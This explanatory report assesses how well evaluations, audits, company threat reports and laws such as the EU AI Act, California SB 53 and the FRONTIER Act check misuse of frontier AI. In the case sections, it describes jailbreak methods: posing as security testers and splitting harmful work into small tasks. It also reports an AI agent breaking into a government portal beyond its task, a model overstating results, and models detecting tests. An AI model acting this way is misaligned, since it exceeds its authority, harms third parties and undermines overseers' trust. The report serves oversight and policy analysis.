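# Can existing verification and oversight systems prevent misuse of advanced AI?

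## What misuse, verification and oversight mean

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time. The skills that make them useful can also help people who want to do damage. A model that writes working software can help write malware, and one that summarises virology papers might help someone plan an attack. Companies, private testers and governments have therefore set up checks, and international bodies have begun to take an interest. Whether those checks would stop a person set on serious harm depends on how well each one works. The answer also depends on what "misuse", "verification" and "stop" mean, since people in this debate often use these words differently.

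### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The user may be a person, a group or a state. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and limited the paper to cases that most would condemn. A typical case is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses a model to write personalised emails that trick a firm's staff into giving him access to its systems.

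In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model equipped to act on a computer by itself) was researching medical spending at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), citing the government's disclosure, reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on documents that contain no sign that anyone wanted a break-in.

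Loss of control is a further step, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. For example, a model might copy its own weights (the trained numbers that make it up) onto computers its developer could not reach. The Medicare agent did nothing like this, and OpenAI could still review what it had done. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for loss of control.

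In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who intends harm: the user, the AI system, or nobody. They warn that real cases will mix these, for instance when a system working against its developer recruits a malicious person to smuggle its weights out. Their definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's wishes. Read strictly, it excludes a developer, or a government directing one, that turns its own model on other people. The definition used here includes those cases, which matters because most safeguards are controls that developers place on their customers.

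### One claim, checked four ways

The claim "this model will not help a novice make a pathogen" may be true because the model lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and refuses. Shah and colleagues treat these as separate arguments needing separate evidence. To show inability, testers try the model with no safeguards in place. To show that safeguards hold, a "red team" attacks them with extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the testers.

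An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped 153 people with minimal laboratory experience do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no protocols and no human help. About half had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

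However, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. These results are too uncertain to support the claim that AI "will not help", and they describe models that are now more than a year old.

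Verification means that someone other than the party making a claim checks whether it is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, describes it as confirming a *specific* claim, commitment or property. Specificity matters because nobody can directly confirm a broad claim, such as that a model will never help any novice. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because methods for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. But an outsider can confirm whether a developer followed its declared testing protocol. A verifier would therefore break the broad claim into narrower ones and check whether the company ran the trial it describes, got the results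 it published, and is selling the model it tested with the same filters. Even if all of these were confirmed, the model could still help a novice.

An audit is a structured outside examination of a company's practices, records and models against stated criteria. It usually includes both evaluation and verification, but its subject is the company. An auditor might ask for test runs left out of the published report, interview the staff who approved the release, and check whether a thief could copy the weights or employees use a version without filters. Brundage and colleagues want this wider view because a sound test of one component can mislead people about the whole.

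Oversight is the power to watch what a developer or user does and to make them change it. A regulator with that power could demand the evidence for the claim, hold back the release or order a stronger filter. A developer has similar power over its customers because it can close their accounts. If no one had this power, the developer could still sell the model after an evaluator, a verifier and an auditor had all concluded that the claim was false.

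### From training to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which an AI system leads to damage. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it, and that use causes an initial harm, which then has wider consequences. Different people can carry out checks at different steps.

A developer first collects data and trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It then refines the model, which learns to refuse certain requests during this refinement. Almost nobody outside the developer can check anything during this stage. A government or international body could learn of a large training run if developers had to announce it and the firms that rent out computing power confirmed it, as the UN board suggests.

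Next, staff use the model inside the company, sometimes long before the public does. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about this stage. The Medicare agent was in use at this stage and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Few people are in a position to misuse the model here (an employee, or someone who has stolen the weights), but they may face the fewest barriers. Private evaluators usually get access only on terms they negotiate with the developer.

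Just before release, some private evaluators test the model under contract, and so do government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. A regulator can demand tests or documents at this stage if a statute gives it the power.

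According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so they generally can't begin until the model is released. The way the developer releases it determines who can carry out checks afterwards. A company that offers the model only through its own service can filter requests and watch for abuse. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run or alter it without the developer's involvement.

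Know-your-customer checks confirm who a customer is and what they intend. An AI developer's customer is often another business, which may use the developer's model to build a public chatbot. If someone then makes a harmful request, only that business may know who they are, if anyone does. The checks therefore have to work both when the developer vets the business and when the business vets its users.

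Past this point, the checks mostly have nothing to do with AI. In the phishing case, which Bernardi and colleagues also use, the first harm occurs when the criminal gets into the firm's systems. Wider damage might follow if the firm makes weapons and the criminal sells its designs to a foreign state. The firm's security staff and the police are the people in a position to notice.

International bodies are not part of this sequence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the reference list of a separate paper, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Both groups assess evidence about AI in general rather than inspecting a particular company's model.

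### Three things "prevent" can mean

Preventing misuse can mean making it impossible, so that a person cannot get the capability from anyone. A developer might try to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, but Shah and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet managed this and that it may impair legitimate uses. The removal would also have to work on every other developer's model. Even if it did at first, the protection would not last, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper and more organisations become able to do it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

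A more modest aim is to make misuse harder by raising the skill, time or money it takes. Trained refusals, filters and identity checks all do this. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on safeguards have become more difficult, though users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The threat of punishment also belongs in this category because it deters people before they offend. Such measures can also hinder legitimate use, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a filter that blocks virology questions also blocks students and vaccine researchers. It is also hard to say how much safety these measures add. Red teams can measure how difficult it is to get a dangerous answer, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to connect that difficulty to overall risk.

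The remaining aim is to catch misuse early enough to limit the harm. How early depends on the plan. The AI users in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a novice who tried to learn virology through a monitored service would probably leave weeks of evidence. A fraudster may need only one good email, and someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no evidence for the developer to find. If a plan needs sixty days, a company that closes the account on day twenty may have done very well, even though it did not make misuse impossible.

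### Five questions to put to any check

1. Does the check cover the actor? Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. These are documents setting out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most measures of this kind remain voluntary. They do not bind a thirteenth company, or a state with its own model. Even the ambitious audit scheme of Brundage and colleagues concentrates on developers of closed models and leaves out firms that only build products on them.

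2. Does the checker see enough? Most outside evaluators have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access: they can put questions to a model and read its answers, but cannot look inside it. Public documents seldom fill the gap, since they rarely allow a reader to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

3. Does the test measure the danger? Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. The laboratory trial found no significant difference in who finished the work. Both results can be right, because knowing what to do and managing it with one's hands are different skills, but a developer who ran only one of these studies would come away with a very different view of its model. There is a further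 difficulty: Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test may not last.

4. Can someone act on the result? The government institutes' findings led to changes because developers made them. A private evaluator who finds a serious problem may have no remedy except to publish, and its contract may restrict that.

5. Does the result come in time? OpenAI's security team had documented the June break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company wrote to the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The email lay for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. That makes three months, in a case where the company was examining its own agent. A result can also come too soon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate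 audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it, or as people find new uses for it.

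## How known cases of misuse were caught

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from "threat reports" that AI companies publish on accounts they have banned. The companies usually say they caught the activity early and limited the damage by closing the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives a reason this might be true. People who run a propaganda campaign use AI to plan it and write the material, so an AI company may see the campaign while they are still building it. A social media site usually sees only what they post. The argument is plausible, but it fits some of the known cases much better than others.

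### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them. It had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to publicly available hacking tools. A human operator chose the target, and Claude then scanned the network, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it, which took one to four hours in one example. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

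The operators got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by telling it that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, that looked legitimate on their own. The attack's persistence eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and authorities. It did not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group had been active.

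The bans may not be the reason the group breached only a handful of its 30 targets. Some of the others may have had good defences, and Claude hampered the group by overstating what it had found and claiming to hold passwords that didn't work. For the organisations that the group did breach, the bans came too late. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and closing a Claude account does not end that access.

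By September 2026 the method had also spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and free software now reproduces much of it. Some of these attackers work too fast for a ten-day investigation to help. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist lasted longer by using stolen customer keys to reach Claude, so the traffic blended in with that of paying customers. That campaign ran for a month and breached at least 14 of 42 organisations.

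### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the operators used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), however, they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior.

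Some false stories from influence campaigns spread widely. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. OpenAI grades influence campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and few get above 2. It gave the campaign behind this recording a 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

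A media outlet was reporting on one of the campaign's apparent false stories in March, seven months before OpenAI announced the bans, so early disruption did not limit the damage in this case. Neither the outlet, which could see the story, nor OpenAI, which could see the accounts, had all the information about the campaign.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 pieces appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The pieces OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, a span of about fifteen months. OpenAI graded the campaign 4. The harm may have been small because readers seldom reacted, but nobody stopped the campaign quickly. An earlier ban might not have achieved much, since OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled earlier ones run without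 AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

The companies have better examples of misuse caught early. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres. Anthropic banned an account behind about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, and said it had acted before the network could build a real audience. I would be cautious about Anthropic's example because the agency registered the sites in mid-2025, the ban came no earlier than December, and the network published at least 8,913 articles. Dull articles would explain the lack of readers as well as an early ban does.

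Anthropic learned of one Russian operation from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, an outside group that investigates Russian influence. An operator in Bangui was using Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI's evidence on the Latin American campaign suggested a connection to the same organisation. A ban by one company may therefore do little to stop such an organisation, because it can switch to another company's model.

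### Rocket guidance and virus research

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests but not all, because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The case supports the companies' reply fairly well, though the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

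In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so this may not be misuse. But when its investigators traced the request, they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service under which Anthropic keeps no record of the content.

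Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The filter still blocked biology questions, so the operator had also changed the platform to send them to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

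Filters can limit harm even when they fail to keep someone out. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals spent weeks using Claude from an unsupported region, but the filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that those two models gave mainly clerical help.

### A warning that stayed inside the company

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence but did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager, then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province claims that OpenAI's safety staff had recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026),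 which relays reporting by the Guardian. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

Teachers, students and a principal who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

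Both sides agree that OpenAI noticed the misuse. It had roughly eight months to act, far longer than in any of the hacking cases. The two sides disagree about the threshold for telling the police. Requiring an attack to be "imminent" rules out most warnings early enough to be useful, but a looser rule would give the police the names of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Nobody knows whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether OpenAI applied its own rule properly. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with the government, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

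### Three months to report a break-in

The Medicare break-in was a malfunction rather than misuse, but it shows how long a company can take to report harm when it alone holds the evidence. According to dates published in Information Age, OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office. The company took up to 54 days to find and document the break-in, and at least 29 more to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

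The seriousness of the email was also easy to underestimate. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. It also explained that the agent had run instructions on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, so other intruders could also have exploited it throughout the delay.

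Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese complained to Altman about the slow disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been compromised. Albanese also said that "at this stage" nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's reporting did not limit the damage, which seems to have been slight.

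### The cases side by side

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | What followed | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of about 30 organisations with Claude | Trained refusals | Anthropic | Start date not given; ten-day investigation | Bans, warnings to victims, better filters | Anthropic |
| Russian campaign in Latin America with ChatGPT | Block on users in Russia | OpenAI; fact-checkers had seen the false stories | Stories public by March 2026; bans announced in October | Bans, information passed to authorities | Johnson |
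| Iranian fake journalists with ChatGPT | Account controls; users hid behind VPNs | OpenAI | Articles appeared over about fifteen months | Bans, information passed to authorities | Antoniuk |
| Rocket guidance software written with Claude | Filters, in part | Anthropic | Not given | Bans; the group still has an offline toolkit | Anthropic |
| Platform for virus researchers using Claude | Regional block and bans; the filter worked | Anthropic | Start date not given | Operator returned within days | Anthropic |
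| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Disputed: the decision not to tell police | OpenAI | Flagged about eight months before the attack | Lawsuits | Bot Mutiny |
| Medicare break-in (not misuse) | Internal agent lacked the usual safeguards | OpenAI | 83 days until the first email | Government taskforce and review; AI safety law planned for 2027 | Information Age |

### What such a record can prove

The table lists several cases of misuse, and even one is enough to refute the claim that safeguards stop all of it. But the table cannot be used to calculate how much misuse safeguards prevent, because the number of cases a company detects depends on both the number of attempts and the share it catches. A hundred detected cases might mean 110 attempts, of which the company caught about nine in ten, or 10,000 attempts, of which it caught one in a hundred. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true,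 and the company may not be able to either. The table also leaves out cases where safeguards worked, because someone who gives up after Claude refuses the first request rarely appears in a threat report.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for how much the AI had helped and the potential harm. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. This may well reflect a real change, since more of the later users were working inside networks they had already broken into. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They had also selected these accounts from a larger number because they had enough detail on them.

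Anthropic says it chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and that they "aren't typical misuse". It also reports finding no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to Mythos's stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may be the reason, or anyone who got past them may have been better at hiding.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is closer to a proper count because it includes the harmless cases, which threat reports leave out. However, such a search still depends on the company recognising who its users are, and it misses whatever they do elsewhere. One Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had been using Claude while also running a private model, which Anthropic could not have monitored.

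Who writes the account also matters. The exact delays in the Medicare case are public because a senator asked for the documents, and the alleged argument inside OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge came out through whistleblowers. Both accounts make the company look slower or less decisive than the typical threat report does. The comparison is not entirely fair, because senators and lawyers take an interest only after something has gone wrong. But threat reports often omit the date the misuse began, and without it readers cannot check a claim that the misuse was disrupted early.

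An outside auditor could better estimate the share of misuse attempts that a company catches by staging a known number of them through ordinary accounts and counting how many the company caught. The result would hold only for the kinds of attempt the auditor thought of.

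## Which developers, models and uses the law covers

An outside auditor can stage misuse attempts only if the company agrees or a law compels it to cooperate, and few laws do. Most AI safety statutes require developers to publish a document describing how they manage extreme risks and to report certain disasters. They contain almost nothing about people who misuse a model, because criminal law already covers those people. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But American prosecutors can't easily reach a hacker working for the Chinese state or a propagandist in Russia, so to stop people like these the law has to place duties on the developer.

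Only three of the seven regimes below bind anyone today. Several set a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | European Commission | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
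| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Services open to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
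| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | US Attorney General and participating states | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

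### The rules already in force

The European Union has the lowest compute threshold and the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets that condition. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand access to a model for its own tests, and order a company to withdraw one from the market. It has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

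The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance some other way. The Code deals with misuse more directly than the Act does, because it requires signatories to assess risks including large-scale hacking and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

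China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring a licence. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If it discovers a customer using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the matter. None of the Western laws here imposes a duty like this. But much of the Chinese assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, and the Measures don't cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

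California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a report on each new model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

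Letting each developer write the promises it has to keep weakens this design. California can punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible, in vague terms.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois statute closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Its main addition is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as a first among the states. It takes effect only in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois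 Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit may also find nothing wrong if the framework it checks compliance with is weak.

### When a harm is large enough to report

The American laws concentrate on catastrophes. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, uses the same figures. No known misuse case appears to have reached these thresholds. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and the fake recording in Bolivia caused political trouble. Even the attacks on 30 organisations using Claude would be hard to fit under the definition unless someone could trace more than $1 billion in damage to them.

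These statutes set a high bar for reporting, with good reason. A company with a billion users can't report every fraudster to the government, and if it did, officials would probably stop reading the reports. But the high bar means that the statutes would not have required reports on most of the misuse that companies have caught, so the public would still depend on voluntary threat reports to learn about it.

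California's definition has another gap, which seems harder to defend. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and no one can get a copied file back. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, so any unauthorised access to the weights would be reportable within 72 hours. I think this is one of the bill's more useful changes, because it would give the authorities a chance to act before anyone used the stolen model.

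The bill makes the same change for loss of control, which in California also has to cause death or injury. This might have affected the reporting of the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI documented at least four weeks before reporting it. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that an agent breaking into a website did not qualify. If it did qualify, OpenAI would have had to report it confidentially to the US Department of Commerce, but the bill's reporting rules do not require anyone to tell a foreign victim.

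The threshold is lower in Europe, where a serious incident under the AI Act can be a single death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories of the Code have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

### A voluntary scheme with export controls behind it

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, covers only the danger of hacking. It directs several departments to build classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.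 These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do.

The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, so it does not let the government block a launch, and a developer can ignore the scheme without breaking any rule.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under the order, the director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, but "the Federal Government" works out with developers whether a particular model meets it, without specifying the director. The order provides no outside check at either step, so the objection mostly stands. The Federation also points out that the order contains no criteria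 for becoming a trusted partner.

Its remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and to have the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. The research centres take no money from AI developers, which is an advantage over private auditors. However, they would be less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

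Outsiders can't judge how the scheme works in practice because the government has kept it secret. An official confirmed on 3 August that the testing framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (a later CBS News report, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the range of models it covered was unclear.

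Export controls also cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that this removed the models from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both descriptions may be right, since a company that can't confirm every user's nationality may have to block all users.

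Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely only after the administration agreed, Axios reported on 8 July. OpenAI objected to making such government vetting permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of the administration, concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Just Security argues that the administration would need a new statute or some existing legal authority to create one lawfully, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt without either. These positions are compatible because, although the order contains no power to stop a release, export-control law gave the government another way to restrict one. OpenAI could see the risk of refusing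 without being taken to court.

The US government has stopped one model launch and slowed another, but it has no public standard for deciding when to step in. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes. Without a public standard, developers can't prepare for the government's test, and nobody outside can tell whether it restricted the right model.

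### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace some of this discretion with rules. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says the draft also covered topics such as workforce training and AI literacy. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on the 23rd.

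Under the July text, developers have more duties the larger they are:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents.
- "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, must also register, publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
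- "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending across the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which deals with vague promises better than California's law does. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to judgement. A model with enormous medical value could pass even if it carried a danger that many people would refuse to accept.

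The bill departs most from state law in that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could rest on a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day order after a full written finding, and would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Wilfully defying an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

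According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would make a repeat of the June episode harder, though perhaps not by much. An administration could still use export controls as before, by saying that a model posed a serious but not imminent danger or that it was worried about foreign competitors.

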